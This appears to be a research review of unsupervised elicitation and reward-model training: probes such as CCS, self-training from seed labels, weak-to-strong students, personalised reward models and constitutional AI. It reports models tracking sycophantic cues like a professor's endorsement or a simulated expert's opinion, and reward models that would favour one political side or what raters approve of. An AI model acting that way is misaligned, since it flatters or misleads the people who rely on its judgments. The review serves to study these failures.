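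Their second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. If we replace p₊ and p₋ with 1 − p₊ and 1 − p₋ for any set of questions, the consistency loss stays the same. For example, two probabilities that added up to 1.1 now add up to 0.9, which is equally far from 1. Farquhar and colleagues also correct the original confidence loss so that it treats values near 0 and near 1 alike, and with this correction it stays the same too. This symmetry can therefore reverse any part of a ranking, while the sign symmetry described earlier only reverses the whole ranking.

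The theorems show only that such probes exist. Most of them may be too complex for the simple kind of probe CCS uses, and training may never find the rest. In practice, the probe that training finds depends on the language model, the prompt and the training algorithm, and none of these guarantees that it will distinguish true statements from false ones.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

To see what the methods find, Farquhar and colleagues planted distracting features in the prompts. Their main tests used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy fell to 50%. PCA and a standard clustering method sorted the prompts by the added word rather than by sentiment. CCS did the same in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting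 weights.

Another version of the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everybody copies, and then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion, largely regardless of the review's content. A probe trained on correct labels still worked well, so the activations contained the right answer. With an instruction-tuned model, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

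In a subtler test, the prompt implied Alice's opinion of the text instead of stating it. The prompt showed her sorting other texts by topic correctly, except for those about companies, which she mislabeled because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then mislabeled new texts about companies as she would. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right topic, so an implied opinion is less distracting than a stated one.

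Farquhar and colleagues point out that, on the film reviews, the probe may just detect whether the proposed answer repeats the word Alice used, rather than how the model represents Alice's beliefs. Either way, the probe did not find the feature the researchers wanted.

Farquhar and colleagues predicted that later methods would have similar trouble. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs is roughly consistent. They expect there to be too many truth-like features for people to inspect each one and pick out the model's own knowledge. Burns had suggested in 2022 that this would be possible because there would be only a few.

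The solution Wen and colleagues present is mutual predictability, ICM's requirement that the model can infer each label from the others. It probably rules out arbitrary properties such as letter counts, which a language model would struggle to infer from examples. But it doesn't rule out Alice's opinion, because a model can easily learn from a few examples that the labels always match it. Recent probes have similar weaknesses. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes from earlier work, and each failed at least one test that set truth against something else, such as following instructions.

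### Tests with realistic distractions

The best current evidence is a February 2026 study by Canavan and colleagues, because it covers more methods and uses distractions that occur in real text. Most of the tests described here used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The methods included CCS, PCA, bootstrapping, and a probe trained with labels on the easy task of comparing numbers by size, in the hope that it would also work on harder tasks. The study didn't include ICM, but bootstrapping had matched the accuracy of ICM's labels in earlier work.

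In one set of tests, the model saw a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. The researchers picked one at random and added a cue that favoured it or made it stand out.

| Added cue | How it appeared | Loss of accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user mentions that a professor got the same answer | More than 10 points |
| Punctuation | Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Less than 5 points |
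| Tense | Past or future tense instead of present | Less than 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the sycophancy cue did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three. This is plausible but partly circular, since the damage is also their evidence that the cue is salient. A better test would be to put two features in competition and ask the model for each in turn.

One experiment used political statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. Each statement had one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method tracked political leaning, as it should. With a prompt about whether it was factually correct, nearly every method still tracked leaning more closely than accuracy. Part of the reason may be that a small model often can't tell whether a politician's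 statistic is right, but the wording usually reveals which side the politician is on. A reward model has the same problem whenever it judges an answer it can't check.

The next result comes from comments on news sites, labeled for several kinds of incivility. When the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels at least about as well as the sexual explicitness labels. Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for this, because sexual content is usually obvious from the words. The model probably had the information it needed and sorted the comments by something else.

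Canavan and colleagues also measured the overconfidence about political opinions described earlier. They calculated how much of the total spread in a method's scores came from the mathematics solutions in the same mix. This share would be near 100% for a method that scored the solutions confidently and gave every political claim the same middling score, and 50% for one that was equally confident about both. No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, even though some ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time. The test is somewhat artificial because the two kinds of text look so different that some methods simply learned to tell them apart.

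*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that bootstrapping failed by marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Nobody had asked for a political judgment, and the language model was a base model, so the lean can't have come from training it to be an assistant. A reward model that labeled its data this way would favor one side on contested questions without anyone having chosen that side.

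### Do combinations of methods help?

A single probe can pick out the wrong feature, so a mixture of many might do better. Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, either random ones or the leading directions found by PCA. In one version, they flipped the sign of each new probe that disagreed with the rest on most examples. In another, they gave the most weight to the probes that did best on the easy labeled task. They also trained single probes on the CCS loss and the easy labels together.

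These combinations improved the results only some of the time. On the PolitiFact statements, only the PCA mixtures avoided tracking politics more closely than accuracy when the prompt asked for accuracy. On the news comments, the same mixtures still tracked toxicity when the prompt asked for sexual explicitness.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes another fix: grouping similar pairs of activations and subtracting each group's own average instead of the average of the whole dataset. If the prompts where Alice says "positive" form one group and those where she says "negative" form another, this should remove her opinion from both. But when Canavan and colleagues tried it on the mathematics problems with the professor's endorsement, it did not appreciably improve accuracy.

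In each of these tests, the researchers knew which feature was the distraction and had correct labels to measure the harm. A developer who uses label-free training because nobody can judge the answers has neither. The training run would look normal, and the model's wrong labels could be as confident and consistent as correct ones.

### The case that values are easy to find

A more optimistic view is that ordinary human values are prominent enough in a pretrained model that even a vague or noisy description is enough to identify them. The best-known version is *Alignment By Default* (2020), by alignment researcher John Wentworth, which starts from the difference between containing information and being able to point to it. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but nothing in it marks where one tree ends and the next begins. Similarly, a perfect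 physical simulation of people would contain their values without providing a simple way to pick them out.

Neural networks trained to predict, by contrast, often do have a simple internal marker for trees, such as one neuron or one direction in their activations. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning a summary that keeps the information relevant at a distance and doesn't depend much on what counts as distant. The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no predictable difference to anything far away, because random noise hides its effect. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, networks should learn such summaries because they can't track every molecule, and different networks should learn similar ones.

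In 2020, Wentworth thought that human values might be part of the natural abstraction "human", much as branching patterns are part of "tree". He estimated a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would develop a simple internal representation of human values. Developers could then give a second system access to this network and train it on imperfect data about what people want. The second system might fit the data most easily by using the existing representation of values. Wentworth put the chance of this working at 10% to 20% if the representation existed, and the chance of the whole path, "alignment by default", succeeding at about 10%.

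He later said that many readers had missed the distinction between human values and the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. He was fairly confident that those things are natural abstractions, but much less confident that the values themselves are, because cultures disagree about values far more than about what counts as a tree.

### Nearby concepts

The main objection is that a good predictor of human writing will learn many concepts close to human values, and one of them may fit the training data better than those values do. People mark an answer as better because it impresses them, so "what raters approve of" will always match their labels at least as well as "what is good for people". Wentworth accepts this danger and says the data must be good enough to point towards human values but too noisy for the system to learn that modeling the raters would fit even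 better. He concedes that this range of data quality "may not even exist".

One reply is that some concepts are more natural than others. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, which answers the complaint that there are too many candidates, argues that a concept is more natural the more strongly efficient learning algorithms are biased towards it. A reviewer of Wentworth's essay gives an everyday example. If someone who doesn't speak your language points at two power outlets in a row, "power outlets" will come to mind much more easily than "places to keep screwdrivers away from", though both ideas fit. By the same reasoning, a few examples of good answers might be enough to pick out "good".

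The reply works only if "good" is more salient than competing concepts. The same reviewer doubts that it is, because the values people express in public contradict each other and include many displays of virtue meant to impress their own group. Another reviewer argues that natural abstractions can reduce the number of labels a learner needs, but not to zero.

### What the experiments support

The evidence supports the claim that networks form the relevant concepts more strongly than the claim that a vague specification is enough to find them. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a simple probe trained on labels could find the right answer even when the label-free methods missed it. The network did represent the concept in a simple form, as Wentworth's argument predicts, but something else was easier for the label-free methods to find.

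Moral concepts are similarly strong. Alizadeh and colleagues tested four base models from three developers, and all four predicted crowdworkers' everyday moral judgments well without labels. This roughly fits the natural abstraction hypothesis. In their tests on different moral theories, the larger Llama model scored about 12 points higher on average than the smaller one, which is consistent with the idea that better predictors form clearer concepts. But OLMo 2, with 13 billion parameters, did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so size alone doesn't explain the results.

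But these scores can't settle the objection about raters, because a model that had learned only what crowdworkers approve of would score at least as well as one that had learned what is good. To tell the two models apart, researchers would need cases where people approve of an answer and later find that it harmed or misled them.

The professor experiment is the closest substitute, because it sets a correct solution against an authority's endorsement. The endorsement lowered accuracy by more than 10 points for most methods, even though the task was school mathematics, where the better answer isn't a matter of opinion. The PolitiFact test is even less encouraging, because its prompt named the intended concept. If the words "factually correct" can't reliably direct a small base model to factual accuracy, "better" is unlikely to direct it to one particular idea of human good.

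Models also don't agree closely on what is best. Reward models built on Llama and Gemma ranked "freedom" and "love" differently even when they learned from the same preference labels. Models seem to make similar broad moral judgments but to differ more in how they weigh two good things against each other, and in most preference pairs a reward model has to compare two acceptable answers.

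## How much do the seed labels decide?

Labeled examples are the most direct way to specify which sense of "better" a reward model should use. A few labels are enough to rule out a reversed ranking, and they can do more if the model's features already separate good answers from bad ones. To measure how much more, researchers have hidden most of the labels in large preference datasets, used a reward model to fill them in, and compared the result with a model trained on every label.

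### Filling in the missing labels

An early test of this kind, published by He and colleagues in November 2024, combined eight public datasets into about 700,000 preference pairs. Llama 3 8B was trained with labels for one-sixteenth of the pairs (43,750), and the two-billion-parameter version of Google's original Gemma with labels for a quarter (175,000). Each model was given both answers and predicted the letter of the better one, and the probability of that letter served as its confidence. Every round started again from the original language model, so only the pseudo-labels carried over from one round to the next.

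The researchers measured success on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with one answer marked as better and one as worse. A reward model's score is the percentage of prompts for which it picks the better answer, so guessing scores about 50. The average score weights the four categories (ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) equally.

| Model | Before reward training | Seed labels only | After three rounds | All labels |
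|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51.99 | 68.83 | 84.19 | 86.21 |
| Gemma 2B | 48.34 | 52.44 | 62.54 | 65.76 |

Self-training closed 88% of the gap between training on only the seed labels and training on all the labels for Llama, and 76% for Gemma. By the third round, only about one in eight of Llama's training pairs still had its original label.

The 88% depends partly on how many labels He and colleagues chose to start with. Llama scored 83.72 when trained on a quarter of the labels without self-training. Self-training therefore helped about as much as quadrupling the labels, and the remaining three-quarters of the labels added only 2.5 points. The researchers gave Llama the smaller seed set because a quarter of the labels would have left little room for improvement.

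The seed labels and the unlabeled pairs came from the same collection. The experiment shows that a small sample of that collection's labels can replace most of the rest. It didn't test seed labels from people who wanted something different.

### Hard chat questions

The scores on hard chat questions show more clearly what passes through the self-training loop, because training on the seed labels lowered those scores for both models.

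| Model | Before reward training | Seed labels only | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 50.0 | 36.0 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 35.7 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 40.8 | 52.9 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 65.4 |

Gemma started at chance, so it had no preference until the seed labels gave it a wrong one. Three rounds of self-training barely changed that preference. Training on all the labels produced the same preference, so neither the shortage of labels nor self-training can be the cause. Llama's score also fell at first, then recovered to 59.2, the same score it reached with a quarter of the labels and no self-training.

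He and colleagues attribute the drop to answer length. According to earlier work they cite, the answers marked as better tend to be longer in ordinary chat and simpler in hard chat. A model that learns to favour long answers will therefore gain on ordinary chat and lose on hard chat. On this account, a small model lacks the capacity to learn when each preference applies, while a larger one can learn both. The explanation fits Gemma's scores, which rose from 52.5 to 90.8 on ordinary chat and fell on hard chat, but the researchers didn't measure the length of the answers their models preferred.

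Llama's recovery is harder to explain by the seed labels alone. Training used no new human judgments after those labels, so the correction probably came from distinctions Llama could already make, which the confident pseudo-labels brought into use. Gemma also recovered on safety. Its score fell from 42.4 to 31.4 after training on the seed labels, which means it picked the worse answer more than two-thirds of the time. The score then rose to 53.8 over three rounds. The same loop corrected one of Gemma's errors but not another, and He and colleagues offer no way to predict which errors it will correct.

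More and better labels since then haven't removed the preference for length. In 2026, Fein and colleagues still found problems with it in five high-quality reward models, including the best available.

### Labels from before the experiment

The number of seed labels doesn't include any labels used to train the starting model. Both language models that He and colleagues used were instruction-tuned. The researchers say these models were not tuned on preference datasets, but this is doubtful because instruction tuning commonly includes preference data.

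The models' near-chance scores before reward training are only weak evidence that any such labels had no effect. A model can represent the difference between good and bad answers in a usable form and still fail to express it as the letter A or B, much as the Llama base models did badly on single claims until a prompt showed them the task. Part of what the models learned from the seed labels may have been the form of the task. To find out, someone would have to repeat the experiment from the base models with the same seed labels.

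The third model in the study, PairRM, is a clearer case. It has only 0.4 billion parameters, and its developers built it specifically to rank answers and trained it on preferences. He and colleagues gave it no seed labels, so the study counts its labeled data as zero, which leaves out that earlier training. They then ran the loop on 990,000 unlabeled pairs. PairRM's average score rose from 58.0 to 70.1, and its safety score rose from 39.8 to 84.1 in a single round and eventually to 88.9.

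He and colleagues suggest that the unlabeled pairs filled a gap in PairRM's original training, which may have included little about safety. The pairs could have exposed it to more dangerous requests, but they had no labels showing which reply to such a request is better. PairRM must have learned that earlier, including from its developers' preference labels.

Even the declared seed labels can number more than a million. *GRAM-R²* started with 40,500 labeled pairs that came with people's written feedback, and used them to train a helper model that explains why one answer is better than the other. The helper wrote reasons for another million labeled pairs, and the reward model was trained on those. Self-training began only after that, with three rounds that each used 500,000 unlabeled pairs from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, followed by a last round of training on the pairs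 with human feedback. A million labels is about ten times the number that offset the difference between Llama and Gemma in Christian and colleagues' experiments.

The eight-billion-parameter version of *GRAM-R²* scored 85.7 on RM-Bench. A model that names the better answer in words, trained on the same labels, scored 79.2, and one with a scoring layer scored 76.0. This comparison overstates the benefit of self-training, because *GRAM-R²* also learned from written reasons and the other two did not. As the training data increased, the most notable gains came within the first 1.5 million examples, a million of which were labeled.

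They also adapted the finished model to questions about science, technology, engineering and mathematics. With 1,000 labeled pairs, it was 17.1 points more accurate than a reward model trained directly from a language model on the same pairs. The adapted model had already learned from a million labels, so its accuracy did not come from the 1,000 pairs alone.

### Starting just above chance

The loop has sometimes improved a seed model that was barely better than guessing. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) used 15% of the labels in each of four datasets. Its loop first keeps pairs in which the model gives one answer a probability above 0.55 of being good and the other below 0.45. When too few such pairs remain, it keeps pairs whose probabilities differ by more than 0.3, which adds answers of more similar quality. The results for Llama 3 8B were as follows.

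| Dataset | 15% of labels | After self-training | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (conversations with an assistant) | 56.9% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| Summarize (summaries) | 58.0% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| UltraFeedback (varied instructions) | 62.5% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | 69.0% | 70.8% | 69.0% |

Across 12 combinations of three language models and four datasets, self-training raised accuracy by an average of 7.88 points. The final models were on average 0.3 points less accurate than models trained on every label, but they were more accurate in five of the 12 cases. On Stack Overflow, self-training had little room to improve this model because training it on 15% of the labels already worked as well as training it on all of them.

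Huang and colleagues offer a proof that the loop won't reduce accuracy if the seed model is right more than half the time and its confident predictions are also right more than half the time in every later round. The proof depends heavily on the second assumption, which rules out in advance the case in which the pseudo-labels become mostly wrong. They write that the method still needs a rigorous theoretical analysis.

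The 50% condition restates the sign symmetry. The loop might make a seed model that is right 43% of the time worse by as much as it improves one that is right 57% of the time. On this view, the seed labels mainly serve to get the overall direction right, and the features learned in pretraining supply most of the detail. Gemma's recovery on safety suggests that one category can start well below 50% and still improve if the model is right more than half the time overall.

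### Labels from a weaker model

Huang and colleagues tested each reward model on the dataset that had supplied its seed labels. This can hide how much a model has learned patterns specific to that dataset rather than what makes an answer good. In 2023, Burns and colleagues examined the problem directly in research on weak-to-strong generalization, training strong models on labels produced by weaker ones. The weak model stands in for human supervisors who can't fully judge the work of a more capable system.

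For reward models, the procedure starts by splitting a preference dataset in half. Researchers train a small "teacher" on the true labels of one half, and the teacher then gives each pair in the other half a probability q that the first answer is better. A larger "student" learns only from these probabilities. If the student's own probability is p, training lowers the loss

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

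which is smallest when p equals q. A student that fitted the labels perfectly would therefore copy every one of the teacher's mistakes. It can overtake the teacher only if it finds the general pattern in the labels easier to learn than the mistakes, for instance because its features already represent what the teacher is trying to express. Self-training from a few seed labels relies on much the same thing, except that there the teacher is an earlier version of the student.

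*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested such students on datasets they had not been trained on. The experiments used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, with teachers of one to two billion parameters and students of eight billion. Students often beat their teachers on the original dataset but lost much of that advantage on another dataset with the same broad aim. A Qwen student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data was 1.48 points more accurate than its teacher on that data, but only 0.52 points more accurate on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset.

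Their results also show that the share of a gap a method closes, such as the 88% for Llama, can be misleading. In one run, the student closed 1,537.5% of the gap between its teacher and a strong model trained on true labels, which was possible only because the gap was tiny. On a different harmlessness dataset, the same student's net score was 0.39 points below its teacher's.

One method in the comparison relied more on the student's own judgment. The student, a strong model, wrote reasons based on general principles, and its teacher, a weak model, used them to choose the label. When Le and colleagues trained a Llama student this way on the HelpSteer3 dataset, it beat its teacher by 9.95 and 6.25 points on the other two helpfulness datasets but did 15.67 points worse than its teacher on HelpSteer3 itself. Probably, each dataset's labels combine a fairly common idea of helpfulness, which the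 strong model already has, with preferences specific to that dataset, and the labels matter most for those preferences.

Le and colleagues' method, ANCHOR, penalizes the student when its internal features move away from where they started. In one setting with students trained on UltraFeedback, it raised their advantage over the teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. It had the best or joint-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons, though a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 still did 2.61 points worse than its teacher on the Anthropic data. The researchers describe the starting features as pretrained, but their Llama student was instruction-tuned, so the penalty also preserves whatever instruction tuning added.

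He and colleagues tested on RewardBench, which is separate from their training data, so their results are less exposed to this problem than Huang and colleagues'. But none of these experiments trains the same model on two conflicting sets of seed labels.

### One pool, many people

Xu and colleagues' PerSPL, published in October 2026, comes closest to such an experiment. It pseudo-labels one shared pool of answers separately for each person. The researchers distinguish known users, whose labels they have during the main training, from new users, whom they add afterwards.

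| Benchmark | Users | Labeled pairs per known / new user | Accuracy for known / new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | simulated | 45 / 9 | 95.7% / 95.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | simulated | 50 / 10 | 71.6% / 71.2% |
| Reddit summaries | real | 100 / 50 | 70.7% / 70.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | real | 25 / 12 | 83.0% / 81.0% |

PerSPL beat seven other methods on all four benchmarks. To see how nine labels can be enough, it helps to look at how little they have to determine. The system learns two to five scoring rules that all users share, and a person's score for an answer is a weighted average of these:

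r(answer, user) = w₁s₁(answer) + w₂s₂(answer) + …

The design represents each user's taste as a blend of shared rules, with positive weights that add up to 1. For a new user, the rules stay fixed and the labels only set the weights. With two rules, this means finding one number, and more labels then help very little. In one HelpSteer2 test, increasing a new user's labels from 10 to 50 raised accuracy from 65.51% to 66.03%. The design can't represent someone whose taste isn't a blend of the shared rules.

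The shared rules and the features they are built on both depend on other people's labels. PerSPL takes its features from Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on human-checked preference labels. A new user's nine labels are the last and smallest set of preference data added to the system.

Different people's labels seem to lead to different rankings, but the evidence is indirect because Xu and colleagues don't count how often two users' rankings disagree. In HelpSteer2, each simulated user gives different weights to five ratings of an answer: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the version where users differ most, many care almost entirely about one rating. In that version, a single model trained on everybody's labels was right 53.1% of the time, and PerSPL was right 65.5% of the time. A shared ranking can't be right for two people who disagree about a pair, so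 the difference suggests that PerSPL ranks answers differently for different users.

The pooled model is a poor benchmark, however, because Skywork-Reward-V2 reached 62.5% with no personal labels. PersonalLLM gives stronger evidence. For its most varied users, PerSPL was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 81.7% for the pooled model and 76.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2. An 11-point lead over the pooled model would be hard to achieve with one ranking for everyone.

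The simulated users differ only in how much weight they give each attribute, though. Their weights can't be negative, so no simulated user in HelpSteer2 prefers the less correct answer, or even the less wordy one, when everything else is equal. The two benchmarks with real people could contain directly opposed tastes, but Xu and colleagues report only average accuracy for these.

Most of the personalisation comes from the labels, not the self-training loop. In tests on HelpSteer2 and Reddit, the unlabeled pool raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points for known users and by 0 to 0.6 points for new users. Only one of the four gains for new users was clearly distinguishable from zero. Without the step that centres each pair's scores, using the pool lowered accuracy for known users by 2.9 to 6.5 points.

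The unlabeled pool was more useful when the labels were unreliable. After the researchers reversed a random 20% of the labels in PersonalLLM, the pool added 3.21 points if the same language models had written the labeled and unlabeled answers, and 0.66 if different ones had. They also reversed up to half of the labels in HelpSteer2. With half reversed, the labels contain no information about anyone's preferences, yet PerSPL was still 6.69 points ahead of the next best method, so at least some of its lead must come from something other than the labels.

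A sharper test would be to reverse all of one person's seed labels and rerun the whole procedure on the same pool. If nearly every pair in the pool changed order, that would show that the seed labels determine the ranking, whereas any kinds of pair that kept their order would be ones the starting model determines. None of the self-training studies described here includes this test.

### Factual labels and political rankings

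Seed labels can also affect a reward model's judgments on subjects the labels don't cover. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, then measured the models' political bias. They started from three sizes of Pythia, a family of base models, so that earlier instruction tuning could not affect the results. The labels came from four datasets: TruthfulQA, claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by language models.

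To measure political lean, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics, matched for style and length. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. This lean was usually stronger in larger models. It was especially strong on labor unions, while the right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation and the death penalty.

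Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the political lean. The first was political content in the labels, but they found it in only about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and they removed what they found before training. The second was style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words such as "not", for example, a reward model could confuse the two. They tested this with a very simple model that uses only short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean for the facts written by language models but not for the other three datasets, and they leave the cause open.

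The labels settled which of two factual statements should score higher, but something else must have determined how the models extended this to politics. One suggestion, in an MIT News article on the work, is that language models learn entangled representations, so training for one purpose can bring out an unexpected bias. Some of the left-leaning statements may also have been better supported by evidence, or GPT-3.5 may have made them more persuasive. The experiment can't separate these possibilities.

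Later studies make pretraining a plausible source of the political lean but don't settle the matter. Fulay and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which models leaned further right before fine-tuning than after it. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found instead that base models' policy recommendations for the United States already leaned left, though generally less than those of chat models. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared open models with the text used to train them. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the text and in the models correlated at 0.88. Eight issues is a small sample, and the text included post-training data.

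Researchers agree more about the lean itself. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many studies and finds that most leading language models lean left to some degree on highly polarised topics, although their stances vary by topic. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) examines reward models specifically and reports that their opinions match those of several demographic groups poorly. Prompting the models to take a particular group's point of view was not enough to correct this.

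Fulay and colleagues' reward models didn't label their own data. But if developers started a self-training loop with purely factual seed labels and an unlabeled pool that included political answers, the first pseudo-labels would probably show the same political lean, and the developers would then be training on political preferences that no person had supplied.

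## What does a written constitution decide?

Seed labels convey a standard only through examples, but developers can also write the standard down. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model replaces human raters and compares pairs of answers using written principles. The resulting ranking depends on both the wording of the principles and how the model interprets them.

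### From a principle to a label

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without asking people which answers were harmful. They started with a helpful model that would follow almost any instruction, including a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. This model answered such prompts, criticised its own answers in light of a principle and rewrote them. The team fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers, then produced preference labels in four steps:

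1. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful prompt.
2. A program draws one of 16 principles at random. One principle favours the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, the principle and the two answers as a multiple-choice question with options (A) and (B). A few solved examples come first.
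4. The program takes the probability that the feedback model gives each option and rescales the two so that they add up to 1.

If the feedback model gives A a probability of 0.12 and B a probability of 0.03, the label is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.03) = 0.8 in favour of A. The feedback model was usually a base model, so it had not been trained on human preferences.

The reward model learns from these labels with the same loss as the weak-to-strong students described earlier. With this loss, a label of 0.8 moves the reward gap towards 1.39 and no further, whereas the pseudo-labels in the self-training loop keep widening it. Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1. They set no confidence threshold, so pairs that the feedback model scored as nearly even stayed in the data with labels near 0.5.

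In another version, the team had the helpful model reason step by step before giving feedback. It wrote better reasoning but had learned from human helpfulness labels. The model usually settled on one option while reasoning, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and assistants trained on such labels gave more extreme answers. The team therefore limited every label to between 0.4 and 0.6. This caps the target gap at ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so a technical setting rather than any of the principles determined how strongly the reward model should prefer the less harmful answer.

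The random draw also makes the reward model learn roughly the average over all the principles, though this isn't written in any of them. This happens because the model isn't given the principle behind each label. If half of the principles give the gentler of two answers a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.3, the reward model will learn a probability near 0.6. Many of the 16 principles were similar, so an idea that appeared in several of them counted several times.

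### What people supplied

Anthropic described the list of principles as the only human oversight, but this is true only of the harmlessness labels. People contributed to the training in at least five ways:

| Human input | What it affected |
|---|---|
| 16 principles | Which answer counts as less harmful |
| Hand-written solved examples | How the feedback model applies a principle |
| 135,296 helpfulness comparisons | The rest of the reward model's training data |
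| 42,496 prompts from crowdworkers trying to provoke harmful answers | Which situations the principles apply to |
| Choices about label limits, wording and when to stop training | How strict or preachy the assistant becomes |

Human helpfulness labels had also trained the model that wrote the first answers. The final reward model learned from the human comparisons and another 182,831 comparisons labeled by the feedback model, so people supplied about 43% of its labels. It gives each answer a single score for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the mix of data partly determines how much help is worth a small risk of harm. The constitution contains no rule for this tradeoff.

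Some human judgments entered through the wording of the principles. Assistants trained for too long became harsh, or told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to hostile questions. The researchers disliked these responses, so they rewrote principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, and thought the answers improved.

### Values as directions

*Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) offers an explanation for why a model that can already tell which answer is less harmful still needs training to write that answer. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training on a model's preference labels. Young's latent value hypothesis is that pretraining encodes human values as directions in the network's internal space, but ordinary text generation makes little use of them. In this account, a constitution selects one of these directions, and the model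 uses it to rank answers.

Let h be the list of numbers that represents an answer inside the network. For a direction v, the inner product ⟨h, v⟩ multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results, which measures how far the answer lies along v. Young makes three assumptions:

- An answer's true safety is ⟨h, v\*⟩ + ε, where v\* is the direction of true safety and ε is noise that the network's features don't capture.
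- The log-probability that the untrained model writes an answer is ⟨h, w⟩ plus a constant for the prompt, where w is its direction of generation.
- Under a constitution c, the model prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(⟨h(a) − h(b), v_c⟩), where v_c is the direction that the constitution selects.

The last assumption is the Bradley–Terry formula with ⟨h, v_c⟩ as the reward. The ideal trained model, derived earlier, multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ is the strength of the Kullback–Leibler penalty. Substituting this reward and taking logarithms gives a log-probability of ⟨h, w + λv_c⟩ plus a constant, with λ = 1/τ. Training moves the direction of generation from w to w + λv_c, and a weaker penalty lets it move further.

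For small λ, the average safety of the model's answers changes by about

λ⟨Σv_c, v\*⟩

where Σ is a table of how the features vary together across the model's own answers. Training makes the model safer if this number is positive. If the features vary equally and independently, v_c only has to point less than 90 degrees away from v\*.

Young illustrates this in two dimensions, with safety along v\* = (1, 0). The untrained model's direction is (0.1, 0.995), so it hardly depends on safety, while the constitution selects (0.95, 0.31). With λ = 1, the sum is (1.05, 1.305). Rescaled to length 1, this is (0.63, 0.78), so the safety component rises from 0.1 to 0.63.

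Because of the covariances in the table Σ, a constitution that favours safety can still make the model less safe. Suppose the second feature is detail, and more detailed answers from this model tend to be less safe, with a covariance of −1 between the two features and a variance of 1 for safety. A constitution that selects (0.6, 0.8) rewards both qualities, but the change in safety is λ(0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1)) = −0.2λ, so the model becomes less safe.

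### Why judging might be easier than writing

Young argues that the gap between judging and writing exists because most training text has nothing to do with values. If only a small fraction η of it does, then w should point only slightly towards safety, with ⟨w, v\*⟩ ≈ η. A constitution is directly about harm, so ⟨v_c, v\*⟩ should be close to 1, and the difference is about 1 − η. For example, a base model may continue one insult with another because such exchanges usually go that way, and still label both as insulting if asked.

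The intuition is plausible, but the mathematics adds little to it, because Young assumes from the start that the constitution points almost exactly at true safety. The improvement formula also requires only that v_c point the right way, not that it point better than w.

The hypothesis also implies a limit on quality. Let ρ be the correlation between an answer's true safety and the part of it that the network's features capture. When choosing between two random answers with normally distributed safety, even the best possible constitution falls short of a perfect judge by an average of

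(1 − ρ)σ_S / √π

where σ_S is the standard deviation of true safety. With ρ = 0.8, the best constitution picks the safer answer about 80% of the time. More labels from the same model wouldn't raise this limit, but a model with better features would. Young's proof covers a choice between two answers and extends the limit to a whole trained model only by appeal to "standard arguments".

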